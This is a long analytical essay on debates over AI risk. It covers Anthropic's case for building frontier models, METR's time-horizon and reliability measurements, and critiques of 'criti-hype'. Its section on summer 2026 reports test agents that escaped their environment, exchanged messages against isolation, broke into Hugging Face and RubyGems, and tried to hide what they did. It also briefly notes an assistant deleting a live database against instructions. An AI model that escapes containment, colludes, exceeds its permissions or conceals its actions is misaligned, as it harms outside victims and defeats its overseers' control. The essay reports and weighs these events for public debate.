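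Small steps also teach people less if the most serious dangers appear suddenly. Anthropic warned in 2023 that even if controlling very powerful AI is impossible, everything might look fine until someone builds it. In that case, experience with weaker models would encourage people to build stronger ones.

Collingridge recommended making reversible decisions and keeping technologies flexible even after they matured, rather than forecasting better. Hoffman also prefers flexibility to a master plan. But Collingridge blamed the inflexibility in his case studies on entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale, and the AI industry has all of these. To follow his advice, a hospital adopting AI would have to keep enough trained staff to go back to its old methods. It would have to pay for them every year, and the company selling the AI would have little reason to suggest keeping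 them.

### A careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders wanted to influence the most powerful models directly. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), they wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably. They argued that solving this problem requires access to frontier models, for several reasons:

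- Some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, so it has to be good enough to judge them.
- Researchers need to know whether a method that works on today's models will still work on larger ones.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on such models are likely to produce convincing evidence.

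The founders admitted that this creates a difficult trade-off. Research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous systems, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

Anthropic also described what it would do in three situations. If safety proves easy, the company's choices matter less, and its research will mainly bring the benefits of AI sooner. If safety is difficult but possible, the company will look for safe training methods and spread them. If safety is practically impossible, it will gather evidence of this and warn governments and other institutions so that they can prevent anyone, including Anthropic, from developing dangerous AI.

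Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, first published in January 2026, describes the character and behavior the company wants its models to have and briefly states the participation argument. The company calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to less careful ones. Commercial success is part of the strategy because it lets Anthropic do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over government policy and industry norms.

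The company also writes that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, so it is defending participation as the best choice in a bad situation. This argument depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, which many critics dispute. Even if the premise is true, it leaves open whether another competitor makes the situation better or worse.

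In *Anthropic*, a published note, Matuschak found the company's 2023 statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss anyone's incentives. The founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up, he pointed out, so a claim that they would resist needed much more support. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. The remarks about commercial pressure in Anthropic's constitution show that the company is aware of the incentives to speed up, but they don't remove those incentives.

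### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, answered a question similar to Matuschak's second one in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He gave the interview in July 2025, about six months after joining Anthropic. He described three ways a competitive frontier company can reduce risk. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract talented people by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on rivals to do the same. And it can tell the world what the strongest models can do, which is useful even if no other company does the same.

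Cheap safety measures matter because they reduce what people in the field call the safety tax, the extra cost a careful company pays and a careless one avoids. Karnofsky compares safety measures to solar power, which needed expensive research before it became cheap enough to compete with coal. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving forbidden help. It took a lot of work to make them effective, and more to make them cheap. Karnofsky also thinks some of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to pay the safety tax, so paying it gives the company an advantage in hiring.

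Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. He says openly that he is not neutral. These ties were part of his reason for joining, since people would not have considered him independent at a nonprofit either. He doesn't ask outsiders to trust Anthropic or any other AI company, and he thinks only government policy can reduce the risk to a low level.

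The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he wanted to help design Claude's character, which he considered an unprecedented philosophical problem suited to his training. He also hoped to see how frontier AI development works after years of writing about it from a distance. He later wrote parts of Claude's constitution.

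Carlsmith puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks his employer, Anthropic, has a serious chance of causing or contributing to such a disaster. He doesn't believe any company has an adequate plan. In his view, the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't justify developing it now, and the only viable justification is that someone else might do it instead.

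He still thinks Anthropic's benefits to the world outweigh its contribution to the race, because a frontier company can share evidence of danger credibly, show others how to test models, and support regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it. But he is less sure of this view than he would like to be, and he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business, including one in which the founders raise the alarm, as they promised, if safety proves impossible.

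One reader commented that the post looked like a complete justification for not joining Anthropic, followed by the opposite conclusion, and that Carlsmith should have worked for an international treaty instead. Carlsmith does discuss efforts to restrain AI development, and says people inside companies can contribute to them too. But he chose not to explain how he compared the job with his other options, so readers can't judge whether he could have done more good elsewhere.

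### Weighing the risks

A simple calculation shows what has to be true for taking part to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Let q be the risk if a less careful developer leads, and p the risk if a careful one does. Let s be the chance that the careful developer's participation changes who leads, and r the risk it adds by making everyone race harder. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is q. If it takes part, the risk becomes:

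s × p + (1 − s) × q + r = q − s(q − p) + r

Taking part therefore lowers the risk only if s(q − p) > r.

As an illustration, suppose q is 30%, p is 15% and s is 20%. Before counting the effects of racing, participation reduces the risk from 30% to 27%. If extra racing adds more than 3 percentage points, the careful developer should have stayed out. The table shows how this limit changes under other assumptions, which are also invented.

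| Illustrative case | q | p | s | Participation helps only if r is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30% | 15% | 20% | 3 points |
| The careful developer has little chance of leading | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Competition makes the careful developer cut corners | 30% | 25% | 20% | 1 point |
| AI is less dangerous than people fear | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1 point |
| The careful developer has a good chance of leading | 30% | 15% | 50% | 7.5 points |

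In the basic formula, a careful developer helps only by leading, but Karnofsky expects much of the benefit to come from measures that other companies copy. If copying these measures reduces the risk from a less careful leader by e, taking part helps when s(q − p) + (1 − s)e > r. If e is 2 points in the starting example, the limit on r rises from 3 points to 4.6. Even a company with no chance of leading would help if e were larger than r.

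One person's decision to take a job has much smaller effects, but the comparison is similar. Carlsmith accepts that an employee should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever the company is already doing. If the company increases the risk, most of its employees probably do too. A safety researcher could still be an exception, because her work may add much more to the benefit than to the race.

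### How much one company can change

Nobody knows the values of these quantities, and people who work at AI companies have reasons to choose favorable estimates. A founder can easily overestimate s, since few people start a company expecting it to fail. Hoffman's Inflection AI, for example, concluded that startups in its field could not keep training large models, and much of its team moved to Microsoft. Karnofsky said he didn't know whether Anthropic would still be at the frontier in a few years.

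Owning company shares makes this problem worse. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on LessWrong asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares when he might have to give advice that would reduce their value. Carlsmith had promised to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value, but he recognized that some risk of bias remained.

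Critics also complain that defenders of participation ignore r. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that the people who later led Anthropic sped up AI twice, first by rapidly scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by founding a "safety-first" competitor. It argues that no safety breakthrough has been large enough to make up for either decision. But it leaves out the details of the company's safety research, on the grounds that they carry little weight, so it gives only half of the comparison.

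In 2023, Anthropic's founders considered r when they discussed the trade-off, and said they generally avoided publishing research that would make AI more capable. Carlsmith also weighs r, but none of them gives even a rough estimate of it that a critic could check.

Safety research and commercial progress are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Karnofsky mentions this as a possible example of a safety measure that spread through the industry, but acknowledges that some see it as a commercial innovation that made AI more useful. If both descriptions are right, the technique increases both e and r.

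Karnofsky replies that the race would continue at nearly the same speed without Anthropic. If the company dropped out, its rivals would welcome the news and take over much of its talent and investment. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shares his worries left the field.

The difficulty with this reply is that it requires Anthropic to have little effect on the speed of the race but a large effect on its safety. Both could be true. Many companies want faster AI, so one fewer makes little difference, while few may be willing to pay for the early development of safety measures. But an impressive new model can lead rivals to spend more, just as a good safety method can lead them to be more careful. Anyone who believes that competitors watch Anthropic closely should expect them to respond to both.

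### When every builder makes the same calculation

Suppose five groups each consider founding a careful AI company. Each thinks it has a 20% chance of taking the lead from a less careful developer, with q at 30% and p at 15% as before, and each would add 2 points of risk by racing. The expected gain of 3 points exceeds the 2 points of added risk, so all five go ahead.

Together the five add 10 points of risk. Their combined chance of leading is less than 100%, the sum of their separate chances, because they take the lead from one another as well as from careless rivals. If the combined chance is 50%, they remove only 7.5 points of risk, so the total rises from 30% to 32.5%. Each group's calculation looked correct on its own but assumed that no other careful company would enter. The result is worse still if some of the five are less careful than they believe.

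Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each does better by going fast, whatever the others do. The remedy is a rule that would benefit all of them if they all followed it, such as an agreement to slow down.

Karnofsky accepts that reasoning for something like littering, but not for AI. He believes too many of the others building AI don't want to slow down at all, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He says that someone who fights off tigers in the wilderness has not betrayed a partner in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith similarly argues that even if Anthropic should follow the policy it wants like-minded companies to follow, this won't influence companies that intend to keep building whatever anyone else does.

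These replies explain why a single company's withdrawal might not stop the race, but the five groups in the example do think alike and still make things worse. Karnofsky answers this more directly by imagining all the worried people leaving at once. He thinks the world would lose their safety work and gain only a slight delay. In the formula's terms, he estimates the whole group's effect and still finds that the benefits of taking part are larger.

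His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that restraint might have worked better between 2019 and 2021, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more worried. Karnofsky partly agreed, though he thought the effect would have been moderate and that people would have made little use of the extra time. If Wiblin is right, joining a frontier company today is easier to justify than founding one was then. The early companies may also have helped attract the investors and rivals whose determination now makes withdrawal look pointless.

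### Doing what others would do anyway

Another objection does not depend on any of these probabilities. People usually don't accept "someone else would have done it" as a defense for a serious wrong. A hired killer is guilty of murder even if his client had another killer ready.

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a less extreme case. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the outcome matters, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignores George's special responsibility for what he does himself and wrongly treats his deepest commitments as just one more item to weigh.

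A safety researcher's position differs from George's in some ways. His work would contribute to weapons even if he did it slowly, whereas she may spend her time looking for signs that a model is deceiving people. She might also believe that safe AI will do a great deal of good. But her employer still exposes people all over the world to a risk they never agreed to. Karnofsky's tigers are a poor comparison here, because someone who kills a tiger in self-defense does not endanger billions of bystanders.

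Carlsmith accepts much of this. He writes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and he thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally. He still believes it is right for at least some people to work at AI companies, even those that do more harm than good. He relies mainly on a fairly strong intuition about particular safety researchers he knows. That intuition is easier to share about someone who tests models for deception than about someone who decides to train a stronger model, and frontier companies employ both.

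## Whether the failures are disappearing

Builders often say that hype critics are describing last year's systems. Newton made a version of this complaint in 2024, when he reported that GPT-4 could answer questions that earlier models could not. If developers keep removing errors, Marcus's case will weaken every year, although the arguments about corporate power and slow adoption will weaken much less. But AI systems' ability to do harder tasks and their reliability on those tasks have improved at different speeds.

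### Longer tasks

The best-known evidence of fast improvement comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced its method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. An agent with a four-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though agents usually finish several times faster than people.

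METR estimates the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos in April 2026. METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A critic who uses examples from early 2025 is describing systems with at most a sixteenth of the horizon METR measured fourteen months later.

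METR's time-horizon scale is less even than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress of 2023 and 2024 fell within this flat stretch, which makes it somewhat less impressive. The finding has little effect on the gains since February 2025, which started above that stretch, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

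It is less certain how far the results apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program scores most of the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It compares the agents to a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so a 16-hour horizon in software is little guide to how well agents would do at, for example, managing a warehouse.

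### Predictions on both sides

When Marcus wrote in December 2024 that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models, OpenAI's newest model was o1, with a time horizon of 38 minutes. Sixteen months later, METR's estimate for the best model was at least 25 times as long. By this measure, he would have lost the bet. He could answer that companies also spent far more money, so the return on each dollar may well have diminished, which a time horizon doesn't measure. He could also say that an agent with tools is closer to the hybrid systems he recommends than a bare language model. These are reasonable replies, but few people who read his prediction in 2024 would have expected the following year's results.

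Scott Alexander makes a similar charge against the psychologist Steven Pinker in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that since GPT-2 in 2019, Pinker has seemed to find it implausible, at each new model, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander is angry at Pinker, and says in the letter that he would enjoy watching him squirm. Pinker's underlying argument is that intelligence is not a single quantity, because any mechanism is good at some problems and bad at others. That can be true even if he repeatedly underestimated how many problems the next model would solve.

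Boosters have missed dates as well. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was not writing 90% of code in general. But by the autumn of 2026, a large and growing share of programmers were supervising agents instead of writing programs themselves, according to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. Amodei was right that AI would take over more of the coding, though it took longer than he predicted. A company that signed a contract or dismissed staff based on his timeline would still have made an expensive mistake.

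### Half the time and four times in five

A 50% success rate is poor for most work, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is some of the critics' best evidence.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to predict the distance. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of an isotope, and the 50% horizon, T₅₀, is its half-life:

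S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. At a constant rate, the agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% probability, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was far shorter than this rule predicts. On the older version of its task suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, then a record. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. On the newer suite, the 50% horizon was 320 minutes and the 80% horizon was 42, against a prediction of 103. Other models on the newer suite also have shorter 80% horizons than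 the formula predicts.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon by METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 19 | 10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 69 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 103 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 232 | 70 |
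| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 350 | 113 | 90 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 960 | at least 309 | 186 |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and some of the earlier rows may predate the correction. The mistake is unlikely to matter much, because the shortfall is large in almost every row.

The 80% horizons in the last column complicate both camps' arguments. They grew more than eighteenfold in fourteen months, so users who need 80% reliability can now hand over far longer tasks. In that sense the failures are disappearing. But at any one time, the tasks an agent can do with 80% reliability are much shorter than the ones in the headlines. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of twelve hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, and most jobs require a success rate above 80%.

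Ord had also calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The 50% horizon reached one hour in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the 80% horizon passed one hour in February 2026 with Opus 4.6. The forecast was right, but partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Ord assumed slower growth than occurred, with horizons doubling every seven months, and a smaller gap between the two horizons than METR found. With the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for the period since 2023, his formula would have predicted a delay of about seven months.

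### What the gap can and cannot show

Tasks of the same length differ a great deal, so the 27-minute figure doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 fails one time in five at every 27-minute task. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this is more useful than one with even odds on every task, as long as the user can learn which tasks belong to which third.

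In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis. Hamilton (2026) had compared AI agents to whales, which live long lives without dying early of cancer even though they have enormous numbers of cells, probably because they correct errors in their cells unusually well. He fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the constant-rate model:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, while a k below 1 gives a curve that looks like that of an agent whose risk of failing falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for the AI models were all below 1, mostly around 0.6, and his estimate for people was about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The lower estimate for people implies that, compared with an AI agent with the same 50% horizon, they would do better on very long tasks and worse on very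 short ones.

With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which gives Opus 4.5 about 44 minutes on the older suite. That is closer to 27 minutes, but still too high. Ord had expected the model to have a lower k, more like a person's, which would have explained the discrepancy. But its estimated k was similar to other agents', and he wrote that he was "pretty puzzled".

Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve cannot support Ord's second conclusion either. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 20 hours and the other half 30 minutes. The failure rate within each task is constant, but over the whole set, success falls to 80% at about 21 minutes and to 50% at about 118. The ratio of these times is 0.18, rather than the 0.32 expected if all tasks shared one constant failure rate. The agent seems to get steadier as tasks get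 longer only because it has already failed most of the hard tasks. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the risk is highest at the start, succeeding twice should be less likely, because the agent has to get through the start twice. If the risk rises as the agent goes on, succeeding twice should be more likely.

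Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models on the older suite, the results suggested a rising risk. On the newer suite, that evidence of a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that separate attempts are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and the data can't confirm either assumption. AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked. Nobody has yet established whether agents' mistakes accumulate within a task as the critics' argument about compounding errors requires.

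Zhao cites a calculation that is more useful in practice, from a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all of four attempts. On average, this length was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas under Ord's original model it would have been four times shorter. Many failures therefore come from particular tasks that an agent cannot do, and fewer from bad luck on tasks it can do.

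### Why the newest estimates move around

METR's tasks are almost too easy to measure the strongest models. The current suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people took on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Across the whole suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR says that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the difference between a horizon of 16 hours and one of 30 for a new model doesn't mean much.

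The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the older suite had a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR doubled the number of long tasks in January 2026, which narrowed the interval to 170 to 729 minutes. The change of tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Together, such shifts made recent progress look faster. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

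The 80% horizon also has weaknesses. METR's curve for each model has only a position and a slope. Unexpectedly good results on long tasks flatten the slope, which can lower the 80% estimate even if the model has got no worse at short tasks. METR described Opus 4.5's gap in roughly these terms. Zhao also cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for differences between tasks of the same length changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The 27-minute estimate is therefore good evidence that there is a gap, but doesn't reliably show how large it is.

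Estimates of the time horizon at a 99% success rate, which much useful work requires, are close to guesswork. Hamilton found that his curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord points out that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. To estimate one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and faulty tasks would heavily affect the result. If two short tasks in every hundred have a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent gets 98%.

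### Reliability in newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy. Their tests directly address the complaint about last year's systems, since they included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in 2026. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much deliberate randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the model allowed it, but the agents still gave different results from one run to the next.

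Some of the variation is harmless. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which matters more to an auditor than to most customers. Their use of computing power also varied, especially on open-ended tasks, and many Claude and Gemini models took many more steps on hard tasks. This makes agents hard to budget for. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, although here too reliability improved less than accuracy.

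With enough capability, a separate measure of consistency would become nearly unnecessary. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time at each task scores (2 × 0.98 − 1)², or 0.92, for consistency, and one that always succeeds scores 1. But the test results don't suggest that agents are about to reach 100% on open-ended work. Rare, serious errors would still need a separate measure, because an agent can complete every task and still expose someone's private data in one of them.

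Several of the critics' familiar examples are old. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice in 2024, a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database against instructions in 2025, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation. Newer models break fewer rules, but the number of harmful errors can still rise because it also depends on how much people use the agents. If the error rate falls to a tenth while use grows a hundredfold, there will be ten times as many errors.

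### Results at work

Tests on prepared tasks can't show whether AI saves time in a real job. To find out, METR ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

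Hype critics often cite this result, and its most lasting lesson is probably about self-deception. If skilled programmers can misjudge the direction of the effect on their own work, testimonials from managers and enthusiasts deserve little weight. The size of the effect may not generalize, because the trial was small, the developers knew their code unusually well, and they used the tools of early 2025.

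METR began a larger follow-up later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, but the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The study therefore probably missed the work on which AI helped most. The follow-up suggests that the 2025 result is out of date, but it doesn't show by how much. Experiments that require volunteers to work without AI will also become harder to run.

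Outside programming, the experience of most users is closer to the critics' description. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed in September 2026 that most people find AI only modestly useful, and described a typical manager who uses it as a search engine and to improve emails. Employees of AI companies, by contrast, spend all day with the strongest models, including some that are weeks away from release. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people worldwide, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, people raised unreliability more often than any other concern. Neither source measures productivity, but both suggest that professional skeptics are not the only people bothered by unreliability.

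### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Singal, they also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI asked METR for help, and METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had been trying to do well in a test of their skills, and they tried to hide what they had done.

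Other cases followed. In September, Futrelle (2026) reported in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, that Anthropic's agents had broken into four companies and Meta's into one. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had reached RubyGems, a store of code that many programmers depend on. The researchers who uncovered that case said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, but OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

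Many people took the Hugging Face breach as proof of capability. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". No agreed scale exists for such a percentage, and agents capable of a competent conspiracy would not have left tens of thousands of messages behind. Cotra's more worrying point is that later agents might hide their activity better. Outsiders uncovered both the Hugging Face and the RubyGems cases, so Futrelle's count would omit any breach that no outsider noticed.

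Others blamed the engineering. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI, describes a pattern of frightening reports followed by debunkings, which usually point to poor programming or bad security. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without volition. The charge of carelessness plainly has some merit when a company learns from the victim that its own test has gone wrong.

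The two explanations are more compatible than they seem, because the breach required both capable agents and weak security. An agent built on GPT-4 would probably have done nothing remarkable in the same environment, because it could not have kept up such a long and complicated effort. Better security might have stopped the agents of 2026. Similar breaches at Anthropic and Meta make it unlikely that one careless team was to blame, and suggest that the industry's usual precautions were no longer enough for agents this capable.

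Hype critics can fairly call the episode a case of unreliability, since the agents broke their instructions. But they usually use the word for systems that fail at easy tasks, and these agents did something difficult that nobody had authorized. Better performance would not have prevented this and might have made it worse. Marcus's argument that a machine need not be intelligent to be dangerous fits the episode better than his argument about unfamiliar inputs. Critics who expect AI to be harmful mainly because it doesn't work have more trouble explaining what happened.

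### The charge of denial

Futrelle compares the breaches to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should assume there are more. He concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. He also cites Jacob Coxon, who warned when he resigned from Anthropic that insiders believe AI could cause human extinction by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who still works there and puts the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%.

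The comparison is limited because companies and researchers began searching for such incidents after the first one, so a sudden run of discoveries can reflect better searching as well as more breaches. Better searching would be little reassurance, though, because it would mean that there had been breaches before anyone looked.

The word "denier" covers people who deny quite different things: that AI agents can do difficult things without supervision, that they are dangerous, or that they are likely to kill everyone. After July 2026, the first of these denials is very hard to defend. Calling the agents machines for extruding text may be accurate, but that description would not have led anyone to expect hundreds of them to coordinate a break-in. Few of the hype critics discussed here ever denied that agents are dangerous, and most have asked for regulation for years. Whether agents are likely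 to kill everyone is still an open question, because a break-in at a software company is far less severe than extinction.

On extinction, the critics question the evidence. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that people who build the technology must know best. It quotes Bender, who objects to how the news constructs expertise and to the neglect of critical voices. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* accepts that the builders' fears are sincere and that the agents' behavior is a real cause for concern, but agrees that the extinction percentages are guesswork. Someone can know how to train a model without knowing how likely a future model is to wipe out humanity.

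A year earlier, in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) called the evidence of a path to artificial general intelligence flimsy. He found the people who worry about AI risk well-meaning, and wanted policy to start with harms for which there is ample evidence, such as systems that misclassify people. His principle still looks sound, but the documented harms now include agents escaping from tests and breaking into other companies, so a policy based on evidence has to address those too.

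Insiders' one real advantage is that they see new models weeks or months before anyone else. Their reports about what today's systems can do therefore carry more weight than their forecasts about the end of the decade. Outsiders could check those reports if they had early access and tests hard enough for the newest models. METR sometimes gets early access, but its tests already become unreliable at 16 hours.

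## Whether warnings of catastrophe serve the industry

Many hype critics doubt the extinction forecasts of people who work at frontier laboratories, and some add that the forecasts are good for business. These critics argue that saying a product could wipe out humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, so the warnings bring AI companies money and political attention, whatever the speakers intend.

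### Criti-hype

In a February 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's promotional claims and turns them into warnings. For example, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* cites the journalist Joseph Bernstein's argument that people who blamed disinformation on Facebook for Brexit and Donald Trump's election were supporting the company's sales pitch. Advertisers who believe that messages on Facebook can swing an election will also expect them to sell products.

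After ChatGPT appeared, people applied the idea of criti-hype to AI. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed it in June 2023. The journalist Brian Merchant wrote that OpenAI wanted people to talk about doom. He argued that scaring off customers "isn’t a concern when what you’re selling is the fearsome power" of the product.

Outside critics who repeat a company's boasts may simply have believed them, but when executives issue the warnings, people start to suspect a sales tactic. The accusation usually combines four claims, which need different evidence:

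- Insiders warn in bad faith. This depends on what they privately believe, which their conduct may reveal.
- Warnings raise investment. This depends on why investors put money into AI.
- Warnings draw attention away from present harms. This depends on what the public, journalists and lawmakers do when they hear them.
- Warnings push governments to race. This depends on why officials want AI, and whether they would want it less if nobody had warned them.

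### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models behave as people intend, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

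The next day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC program *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". By then Coxon's warning had 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone*, and members of Congress from both parties were calling for new rules.

Critics soon replied. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls warnings of catastrophe "doom trolling". He imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* argues that most insiders who raise the alarm want people to accept AI as inevitable, so that the public discusses how to build it rather than whether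 to. That description poorly fits Coxon, who quit, and Anthropic, which had already called for slower AI development worldwide.

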